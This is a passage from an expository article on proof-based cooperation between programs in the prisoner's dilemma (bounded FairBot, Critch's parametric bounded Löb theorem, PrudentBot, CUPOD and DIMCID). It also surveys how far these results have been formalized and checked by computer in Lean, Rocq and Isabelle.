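If Nelson had been right, FairBot would still exist and satisfy its rule, but PA would prove every sentence, so FairBot would cooperate with everyone and DefectBot would exploit it. Chow expects that if mathematicians found a contradiction in PA, they would analyse it and adopt a system that avoids it. A programmer could then repair FairBot by replacing PA's proof-checking formula in the template with the new system's and applying the diagonal lemma again.

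## Do the results survive when the search for proofs is limited?

Two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is large enough, though nobody has worked out how large it has to be. PrudentBot's results are harder to extend to limited searches because its second test requires a proof that another search fails.

### FairBot with a limit

The FairBot of the earlier sections is a formula of arithmetic, not a program that a computer could run, because a failed search through all of PA's proofs would never end. Critch (2016) studies a version that gives up after a fixed length:

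```
FairBot_k
Input:  source code of the program X
Output: C or D

for each string of at most k characters:
    if it is a proof that X returns C on FairBot_k's code:
        return C
return D
```

The limit ensures that FairBot_k always returns a move. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

If k is too small, FairBot_k defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and the sentence FairBot_k must prove mentions both programs, so 10 characters are too few even to state it. A billion characters is about 200,000 pages, which Critch and colleagues consider more than enough to prove a simple fact such as what DefectBot returns. It is less obvious that any limit is enough when FairBot_k plays itself, because raising k also changes the program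 that the proof is about.

The 2014 paper on FairBot originally stated that its results have bounded versions. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note that "bounded analogues of these results have yet to be proved". In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that he was suspicious of such claims before he proved his own theorem. Several people had told him they expected bounded FairBots to cooperate, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof, and he knew that a claim is sometimes hard to write up because it is false.

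### Why Löb's theorem is not enough

Let □_k φ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. For a fixed k, let p be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k. PA can prove □_k p → p from the program's code. Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □p → p, meaning that a proof of any length would make FairBot_k cooperate. But FairBot_k never reaches proofs longer than k characters, so they would not make it cooperate.

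The proof of Löb's theorem fails if we replace every box with □_k, because the step from □Ψ to □□Ψ no longer works. Suppose Ψ has a proof of k characters. To prove that this proof exists, we have to describe it and check each of its steps, which generally takes more than k characters. So each box in the argument needs its own limit. These limits grow as the argument proceeds, and the last one must still be no larger than k.

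Critch solves this by treating k as a variable and proving the result for all large k at once. Writing down k takes only about lg k digits, where lg is the base-2 logarithm, so the lengths in the argument grow slowly with k, while FairBot_k's limit is k itself. Critch notes that the logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied consistency statements with bounded proof lengths. Those results did not quite apply, because the bots' code refers to the length of the proofs about them.

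### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

The theorem applies to a proof system S, such as PA or an extension of it. S must be able to express every computable function, write the number k in about lg k characters, and introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof. It must also have bounded versions of the three derivability conditions. In slightly simplified form, with q standing for c · lg k, where c is a large enough constant, these are:

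- **Quoting.** If S proves φ(k) for all k, then S also proves that each φ(k) has a proof of at most q characters. Such a proof consists of the general proof, whose length is fixed, and a step that puts in the particular number k.
- **Combining.** If φ → ψ has a proof of a characters and φ has a proof of b characters, then ψ has a proof of at most a + b + q characters, and S can prove this.
- **Checking.** If φ has a proof of at most a characters, then the sentence □_a φ has a proof of at most e(a) characters, and S can prove this too. Critch calls e a proof expansion function.

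Now let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than e(c · lg k) for every constant c. Suppose that, for some number k₁,

S ⊢ ∀k > k₁ [□_f p(k) → p(k)],

where the subscript f stands for f(k). The theorem states that there is then a number k₂ for which

S ⊢ ∀k > k₂ p(k).

To prove it, we choose a function g that grows faster than every multiple of lg k but slowly enough that g + e(g) + 3q is eventually smaller than f. If f(k) is k and e is a polynomial, g(k) = (lg k)² will do. The diagonal lemma gives a formula Ψ(k) that satisfies line 1 below. S can then carry out the following argument for every large enough k:

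1. Ψ(k) ↔ [□_g Ψ(k) → p(k)], by the choice of Ψ.
2. The left-to-right half of line 1 has a proof of at most q characters, by quoting.
3. Suppose that □_g Ψ(k) is true. Then □_g Ψ(k) → p(k) has a proof of at most g + 2q characters, by combining the proof of Ψ(k) with line 2.
4. □_g Ψ(k) has a proof of at most e(g) characters, by checking.
5. p(k) has a proof of at most g + e(g) + 3q characters, by combining lines 3 and 4.
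6. This length is smaller than f, so □_f p(k) is true.
7. p(k) is therefore true, by the assumption of the theorem.
8. Lines 3 to 7 establish □_g Ψ(k) → p(k), so Ψ(k) is true by line 1.
9. Ψ(k) has a proof of at most q characters, by quoting line 8.
10. Since q is smaller than g, □_g Ψ(k) is true.
11. p(k) is true, from lines 8 and 10.

### From the theorem to cooperation

Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) be k. From the program's code, S proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for every k. The theorem then gives a proof that p(k) holds for all k above some k₂. To get a proof for one particular k, we put that number into the general proof, so the length is a fixed number of characters plus a multiple of lg k. Once k is large enough, this proof fits within k characters, so FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. As with the original FairBot, the argument does not assume that the proof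 system is sound.

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) objected that k₂ in this application might be one of the nonstandard numbers that some models of PA contain. Real FairBots, which can search for only an ordinary number of steps, would then never find the proof. But k₂ can't be nonstandard, because we choose it outside S and its numeral appears in the proof that S gives us, and nonstandard numbers have no numerals. The worry would be justified if S proved only that some threshold exists and we also had reason to doubt that S is sound.

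The argument so far covers two copies of one program. When the programs differ, the proof limit may be too short even to state that the opponent cooperates. Suppose that FairBot_m plays FairBot_n, and n is so large that its digits alone fill more than m characters. Then no proof within FairBot_m's limit can mention FairBot_n. Critch therefore adds to the limit an amount that depends on the length of the opponent's code. For a function G, he calls a family of programs A_k "G-fair" if S proves that whenever "X cooperates with A_k" has a proof of at most k + G(length of X) characters, A_k cooperates with X.

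His second theorem is about any two G-fair families A and B, where G grows fast enough. There is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above r. We can derive this from the bounded Löb theorem as follows:

1. Let p(k) be "for all m and n greater than k, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other".
2. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters. For any m and n greater than k, putting these two numbers into the proof adds at most a multiple of lg m + lg n characters.
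3. A_m may search up to m + G(length of B_n) characters. Since m is greater than k, half of m covers the original proof. For large m, the other half covers the multiple of lg m.
4. The code of B_n contains the number n, so its length is at least about lg n. If G(x) eventually exceeds every multiple of x, the allowance covers the multiple of lg n.
5. A_m therefore cooperates, and B_n does too by the same reasoning. So a proof of p(k) with at most k/2 characters implies p(k), for all large k, and the bounded Löb theorem gives p(k).

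Each program only has to cooperate whenever a short enough proof shows that its opponent will. CooperateBot meets this condition trivially because it always cooperates. The programs don't have to search for proofs, defect by default or resemble each other.

### The growth condition and the "repaired" argument

The growth condition needs to be stated more carefully than it usually is. In the 2016 preprint, Critch states it as a comparison of how fast f and e actually grow, without requiring that S can prove it. But lines 6 and 10 of the proof use such comparisons inside S, so S must be able to prove them.

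A counterexample shows that the difference matters. Let p(k) be the statement that no number up to k codes a PA proof of a contradiction. Let f(k) be k if p(k) is true, and 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, f(k) is k for every k, so it grows fast enough. PA also proves □_f p(k) → p(k) for every k, because if p(k) is false then f(k) is 0, and no proof has 0 characters. If the theorem held for this f, PA would prove p(k) for all large k, which would amount to proving its own consistency. A consistent PA cannot do that. The theorem fails here because PA cannot prove that f keeps growing.

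The version in the 2022 paper also states the growth condition from outside S. Through a slip in notation, it requires f(k) to eventually exceed c · lg k only for some positive c, not for every c. Suppose f(k) is such a small fraction of lg k that the sentence k ≠ k is longer than f(k). Then S can prove that k ≠ k has no proof of length f(k) or less, so the theorem's assumption holds for a false sentence. Neither problem affects the cooperation of two FairBots, because f(k) is then k, and PA easily proves that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of lg k.

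This is probably the background to a puzzling open problem in the survey *Math for AI safety*. The problem is to establish "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem" for a specific system, and then to use "the repaired cooperation argument" to calculate a threshold for k. "Internal domination" most naturally means that the system itself proves the growth condition. The problem is stated without explaining what was wrong with the cooperation argument or what the repair is. For the full context, the survey refers readers to an online repository of problems. According to its author, Levine, the repository began as more than 100 pages generated by the AI models Claude and GPT.

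The published versions do not settle the matter either. The journal article, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), presents the same pair of results, one on proof systems and one on robust cooperation, and its abstract mentions no correction. One difference is that the preprint, as Stevens quotes it, requires S to prove □_f p(k) → p(k) for every k. The 2022 paper, which presents its version as a special case of the journal theorem, requires this only for k above some k₁. This makes the theorem easier to apply but not stronger, because we can replace p(k) with "if k is greater than k₁, then p(k)".

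Duclaux and colleagues have since removed the doubt for two copies of FairBot_k in one system, PA with constants for the two actions. The 2022 paper assumes that checking a proof takes a number of characters proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. They also checked the whole argument by computer, and only the size of the threshold remains unknown.

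### How large must k be?

No one has published an explicit value of k above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but do not calculate it. A rough estimate shows how much depends on the cost of checking proofs. Suppose that g(k) is (lg k)² and we ignore every constant in the argument:

| Cost of checking a proof of x characters | Condition on k | Holds for all k above |
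|---|---|---|
| x | k > (lg k)² | 16 |
| x¹⁶ | k > (lg k)³² | 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ |

These figures are not estimates of the real threshold. The constants could raise them considerably, and a more efficient proof could lower them. The large figure may also reflect how Duclaux and colleagues proved their bound more than the work needed to check a proof.

For Löb's theorem in general, *Math for AI safety* asks how long the shortest proof of P can be if □P → P has a proof of k symbols. The survey asks for a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants, in some standard system. As a first step, it suggests choosing a weak proof system and two specific programs, and finding the smallest k at which they cooperate.

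Trying every string in turn would be impractical even for a modest k. The sample code in the 2022 paper uses an alphabet of 100 characters, so a limit of 50 characters allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ strings. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they will cooperate within a fraction of a second. They conjecture that a version with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer, and ask how different the two programs could be before this stopped working. Programs that simulate each other, and occasionally act without simulating so that the process ends, need no proofs.

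### Bots that reason about conditionals

Critch, Dennis and Russell's 2022 paper applies the bounded theorem to several new programs and lists ten open problems, some of which Duclaux and colleagues have since settled. The same argument that shows two copies of FairBot_k cooperate also shows that two copies of CUPOD, the mirror image of FairBot, defect for large k.

Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other when k is large, even though each one's cooperation is conditional on the other's. A few more lines turn a proof that both cooperate into a proof of the required implication. If the first proof has at most k/2 characters, the longer one still fits within k, so both programs cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem then shows that they cooperate without assuming that such a proof exists.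 Critch and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that CIMCIC and FairBot_k cooperate with each other.

Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC is equivalent to FairBot. If a is "CIMCIC cooperates" and b is "its opponent cooperates", the rule is a ↔ □(a → b). To solve this with the method for boxed equations, we first replace the box with ⊤, which gives a = ⊤, and then substitute ⊤ for a inside the original box. The result simplifies to a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's rule.

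DIMCID is meant to prevent exploitation. It defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection, and otherwise it cooperates. The 2022 paper gives its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and states that both players cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong, because DIMCID defects against any given opponent when k is large enough. Let d be "DIMCID defects" and b again be "its opponent cooperates". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬d → ¬b, which is vacuously true whenever d is true. A short proof of d therefore gives a proof of the implication, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, d follows.

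The results also extend to programs that act at random. In another variant, a program cooperates with probability r if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least r. If two such programs have large search limits, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2r − 1, or at least r² if their random choices are independent. For r = 0.9, these figures are 0.8 and 0.81.

### Proving that a search fails

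All these arguments concern searches that succeed. A program can show that a search succeeds by giving the proof it would find, but showing that no such proof exists is harder. GL doesn't distinguish long proofs from short ones, so solving a match in GL doesn't tell us whether the bounded version has the same outcome. The open problems listed by Critch and colleagues include developing a version of GL that tracks proof lengths and a version of the Haskell program for modal agents that reports how large a k each match requires.

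Duclaux and colleagues show that S can't always prove within k characters what a program does after its search for a proof of at most k characters fails. They consider a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If S is sound, the search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate, and the proven statement would be false. The program therefore defects, but S can't prove this within k characters, because the search would have found that proof.

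This matters for PrudentBot, which cooperates only after proving that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot because its search fails, and proving that it fails amounts to proving that S contains no contradiction of up to about k characters. For any particular k, S can prove this by examining every string, but the proof is enormous. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that a proof that S has no contradiction of up to n characters needs at least n^ε characters, for some ε greater than 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it remains open whether about n characters are enough. If both of PrudentBot's tests have the limit k, the outcome depends on this question. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot_k if the required proofs fit within k, and otherwise defects in both matches.

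The original PrudentBot avoids a similar difficulty by running its second test in PA+1. A bounded PrudentBot can instead give its second test a much larger limit, K, which is long enough for a proof that examines every string of up to k characters. S can then show that FairBot_k passes the second test, without knowing whether S itself is consistent:

- If no string of up to k characters proves that DefectBot cooperates, then examining them all gives a proof, of at most K characters, that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot.
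- If some string does prove it, S is inconsistent. It then proves everything, including that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, and needs only slightly more than k characters to do so.

The second test therefore succeeds in either case, and S has a short proof of this. Only the first test remains, and its limit is still k. By the bounded Löb theorem, PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot_k for large k, and the same reasoning applies when PrudentBot plays itself. If S is consistent, PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot, because S proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. However, an exhaustive search up to K takes far longer than one up to k. The solution also isn't guaranteed to work against a FairBot whose own limit is much larger than k, because K may then be too small to allow a proof that the opponent's search fails.

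## How much of the argument has been checked by computer?

Computers have checked most of the mathematics behind FairBot, including Löb's theorem for PA, the link between GL and arithmetic, and the cooperation of two FairBots with limited proof search. The main uncertainty is about the 2014 theorems on modal agents. A Lean library formalizes these agents, but it is unclear how many of the theorems it covers and whether it starts from arithmetic.

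### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small part of it, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. The ones relevant here are Agda, HOL Light, Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs, but they still have to check the assumptions and the theorem statements. An author can add axioms, and in Lean can write `sorry` in place of a proof. The kernel also doesn't check that a definition named "FairBot" describes the intended program.

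A formalization's assumptions matter especially for Löb's theorem, because its proof takes only twelve lines once we have the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions. A formalization that assumes the conditions skips the hard part, which is to write out the formula Prov(x) and prove that it satisfies them.

### Löb's theorem

In 2016, Benya Fallenstein, a co-author of the 2014 FairBot paper, wrote a proof of Löb's theorem in Agda with Jason Gross and Jack Gallagher. In their unpublished paper, they call the method "dependently typed quining". It works with programs that contain their own code, in a language whose types can express mathematical statements. It does not deal with PA's formula Prov(x).

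Lawrence Paulson formalized Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in Isabelle in 2015, coding formulas as finite sets instead of numbers. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025) extended his work to Löb's theorem by adding about 100 lines and no axioms.

They also looked for a less laborious proof in Rocq. They assumed a version of Church's thesis, an axiom stating that every function f on the natural numbers is described by a formula in PA. This means that for each particular number n, PA proves that the formula holds of n and a second number exactly when the second number is f(n). The axiom is consistent with Rocq's logic, and it avoids translating each function into arithmetic by hand. From it they derived the diagonal lemma, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and Tarski's theorem.

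The axiom is too weak for Löb's theorem because it covers particular numbers but not general statements. For the function that adds one, the axiom supplies a formula A(x, y) for which PA proves A(0, 1), A(1, 2) and every other such instance, but this does not guarantee that PA proves ∀x A(x, x + 1). The second and third derivability conditions need general statements of this kind because they concern an arbitrary proof of φ, whose code number is unspecified.

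Bailitis and colleagues' Rocq proof of Löb's theorem therefore assumes that the provability formula satisfies all three conditions. To start removing this assumption, they added symbols for lists to the language of PA, wrote a candidate for the provability formula, and proved that it satisfies the first two conditions. Condition 2 took about 400 of their 2,600 lines of code. They left condition 3 for future work.

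In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) proved all three conditions in Lean, using the ordinary language of arithmetic. Their proof covers PA and many other theories, but a theory must have a mechanically checkable list of axioms and include at least IΣ₁. This is the fragment of PA that allows induction only for formulas of the form "there is a number with property P", where a computer can check whether a given number has P. As far as they know, nobody had previously formalized the second incompleteness theorem entirely within arithmetic.

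Saitou and Noguchi take an arbitrary model of IΣ₁, which may contain nonstandard numbers, and show that the required statement is true in it. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement true in every model of a theory is provable in that theory, so they don't have to write out long derivations in IΣ₁. Such derivations would be especially awkward for condition 3, which is itself about what PA can prove about its own proofs. They describe the problem as working with "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system".

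The Lean proofs also treat the consequences of each property of a provability formula separately. For example, the second property of Rosser's predicate is that if PA refutes φ, then PA also proves that φ is not provable in this sense. A Lean proof shows that for any formula with this property, PA proves the version of its own consistency statement that uses that formula.

### Provability logic

The calculations with worlds rely on the theorem that GL proves every formula that is true in all its models. Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi checked this theorem in HOL Light and also wrote an automatic prover for GL. Several other groups have formalized parts of GL, but Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier formalization of its connection to arithmetic.

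The bots depend on one direction of that connection, arithmetical soundness, which states that translating a theorem of GL into arithmetic always gives a theorem of PA. Soundness follows from the derivability conditions and the version of Löb's theorem that PA itself proves, and Saitou and Noguchi had established both. They also proved the converse, Solovay's completeness theorem, which is much harder. They finished the incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem in April 2025. These proofs contained no AI-generated code, although some of their later proofs in modal logic used AI.

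The fixed point theorem, which gives each boxed equation a solution, also has a formal proof in Gignoux's Lean project, *Craig Interpolation for GL via Coalgebraic Proofs in Lean 4*. The project is mainly about interpolation, the property that if GL proves A → B, then it also proves A → C and C → B for some formula C containing only letters that A and B share.

Gignoux's proof of interpolation uses circular proofs, in which a branch may end by returning to an earlier line. For the modal cases of the fixed point theorem, the project uses Reidhaar-Olson's construction, which also underlies the method of replacing boxes with ⊤. The project contains no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Saitou and Noguchi describe the project's fixed point result as a special case, and their formalization also covers the fixed point theorem.

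### Bots with a limited search

Two Lean projects from 2026 formalize bots that search for proofs up to a fixed length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, covers all 45 matches among nine programs, including each program against itself. People wrote a proof of each outcome for Lean to check. The researchers then built an AI system that turns a strategy described in ordinary language into a theorem with a Lean proof. The system reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes on its own.

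The abstract of *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* does not state whether the project constructs the bots' proof system or assumes one with suitable properties. It also doesn't state whether the project proves the bounded Löb theorem. If the project assumes the theorem instead, the cooperation of two FairBots follows in a few lines, and Lean would have checked that step but not the theorem itself.

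Duclaux and colleagues construct the proof system and prove the bounded Löb theorem for it. Critch and his co-authors had not specified the system, requiring only that it extend PA and handle proofs efficiently enough. The new system, S, is PA with the two action constants described earlier, written here as c_C and c_D. One of them is 0 and the other is 1. A proof in S is a tree with a finite set of formulas at each node. Its length includes every symbol at every node, so a formula that appears at ten nodes is counted ten times.

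Most of Critch's efficiency requirements are easy to meet in S. For example, writing k in binary takes only about lg k symbols. The exception is the requirement that S can verify its own proofs in a reasonable number of symbols, which is the bounded form of condition 3.

Duclaux and colleagues first proved the bounded Löb theorem and the cooperation of two FairBots by assuming this requirement. They then proved the requirement, so neither result assumes it any longer. That proof takes up 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. The finished project contains no `sorry` and adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones.

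AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. This doesn't make the proofs less reliable, because the kernel checks them however they were produced. The kernel does not check whether the definitions are the right ones, but Duclaux and colleagues themselves designed the definitions and the theorem statements.

### FairBot against CUPOD

The best-known new result is the match between FairBot_k and CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and his co-authors had listed it as an open problem. In Lean, the result has this form:

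```
OutcomeSpecA .universal (bot DupocBot) (bot CupodBot)
  (some (.D, .C))
```

DupocBot is FairBot_k. The word `universal` means the result holds for every search limit k. The last part means that FairBot_k defects and CUPOD cooperates.

The proof is the symmetry argument described earlier, which relies on exchanging C and D throughout programs and proofs. Duclaux and colleagues call this operation transposition. S includes the axiom about the two constants in both orders, so exchanging the constants in a proof gives another proof of the same length.

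Transposition also has to work for sentences about programs. If TX is the program X with C and D exchanged, then "X plays C against Y" must become "TX plays D against TY". This would fail if sentences named programs in the usual way, by their code numbers. A numeral contains neither c_C nor c_D, so exchanging the constants would leave it unchanged, and the new sentence would still be about X instead of TX. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a name that contains the constants. They start from the smaller of the code numbers of X and TX and apply an operation that fills in the program's actions using c_C and c_D. The resulting name refers to X if c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, and to TX if the values are swapped.

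The theorem is therefore about a proof system designed to be symmetric. It does not automatically apply to a bot that searches for proofs in ordinary PA, with C fixed as 1 and D as 0. There, swapping C and D might turn a short proof into a longer one, or into something that is not a proof. The outcome is probably not just an effect of the symmetric design, because the calculation on the chain of worlds doesn't use this symmetry and gives the same result for bots with no search limit.

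### A mistake in the earlier work

The Lean project also confirms that Critch and his co-authors were wrong about DIMCID's match with CooperateBot, because DIMCID defects against any given opponent when k is large enough.

The correction also settles their open problem about FairBot_k and DIMCID. For large k, DIMCID defects. Because S is sound, it cannot prove the false statement that DIMCID cooperates, so FairBot_k's search fails and FairBot_k defects too.

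The mistake shows why computer checking is useful here. Specialists made it in a paper that warned readers about surprising results, and it concerned one of the simplest possible opponents.

### Outcomes that depend on proof length

The project's main table covers 78 matches among twelve programs. Lean checks a definite outcome for 69 of them. The outcomes of the other nine each depend on a question about proof length, and Lean checks a theorem that gives the outcome for each possible answer. A separate table covers the bounded PrudentBot, some of whose matches also depend on proof length.

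One of the nine matches is between FairBot_k and CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's. FairBot_k's code is different, so CupodTrollBot's proof search fails and it cooperates for every k. FairBot_k also cooperates if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so FairBot_k needs a short proof that another search of length k fails.

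If such a proof fits, both programs cooperate. Otherwise FairBot_k defects and gets the highest payoff. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the proof fits, S can also prove, in only slightly more than k symbols, that S has no proof of a contradiction with up to almost k symbols. It is not known whether proofs this short exist, and the same open question affects the bounded PrudentBot.

Another of the nine is CUPOD's match with CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and his co-authors had ruled out the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show what determines which of the other three outcomes occurs when k is large:

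| Does CIMCIC find its proof? | Does CUPOD find its proof? | CUPOD | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| No | Yes | Defects | Defects |
| No | No | Cooperates | Defects |

Both searches cannot succeed, since CUPOD would then have proved that CIMCIC defects while CIMCIC cooperates.

When Duclaux and colleagues need a single table of outcomes, they assume that proofs of failed searches do not fit. They call this a convention, and none of their theorems depend on it.

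### Do the formal bots match the informal ones?

Ten definitions determine what the theorems of Duclaux and colleagues mean. They include the language and axioms of S, the length of a proof, the formula □_k, the code numbers and names of programs, and the rules for what a program plays. The project also relies on definitions, such as that of PA, from Saitou and Noguchi's Lean library *Foundation*. A reader who accepts these definitions can rely on Lean's kernel to check the proofs.

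The formal FairBot_k chooses its action according to whether S has a proof of length at most k, whereas the pseudocode goes through strings one at a time. An exhaustive search would give the same result, because there are only finitely many proofs of that length. Nobody runs the search in practice, so each outcome is a theorem about what the programs would do.

The Lean version differs from Critch's in two small ways. Critch's limit counts the characters in a written proof, whereas the Lean version counts the symbols at every node of a tree. The value of k above which two FairBots cooperate may therefore differ between the two versions, although neither value is known. The matches in the table also give both players the same limit, so they do not include Critch's more general result about FairBots with different limits.

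The soundness of S is proved in Lean rather than assumed, by showing that the natural numbers satisfy the axioms of S when c_C is 0 and c_D is 1. But Lean's logic is much stronger than PA, strong enough that *Foundation* includes a proof that ZFC is consistent. Someone who doubts PA, as Nelson did, would have at least as much reason to doubt a soundness proof in Lean.

### The 2014 theorems on modal agents

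The closest earlier work that Duclaux and colleagues identify is *ModalAgents*, part of a Lean library that A. M. Berns released in 2026. It formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, with no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues do not say which of the 2014 theorems *ModalAgents* includes, or whether its agents are formulas of arithmetic or only formulas of modal logic.

A computer check done purely in modal logic would cover only part of the argument. For example, it could prove in GL that the equations p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p have the solution ⊤ for both letters, but not that arithmetic contains two bots whose actions satisfy these equations, which is what the doubter originally asked about FairBot.

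A check from start to finish would have four parts:

1. Define agents as formulas of arithmetic, and use the diagonal lemma to construct the modal agents.
2. Show that the equations for each match have exactly one solution in GL.
3. Use arithmetical soundness to show that PA proves each agent's action equivalent to that solution.
4. Use the soundness of PA to determine whether the solution is true, and so whether the agent cooperates.

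Saitou and Noguchi's work supplies the main general theorems for the first three parts, and for the fourth, Lean can prove that PA is sound. The remaining work is specific to the bots. Someone would have to define modal agents and their ranks, prove by induction that every match has a solution, and work out the equations for each match.

There is no clear evidence yet that anyone has completed all four parts. The cooperation of two FairBots with a limited search has therefore been checked more thoroughly by computer than the 2014 theorems about FairBots with an unlimited search. However, the deepest theorems behind the 2014 results now have formal proofs, and the remaining steps are short enough for a reader to check by hand.
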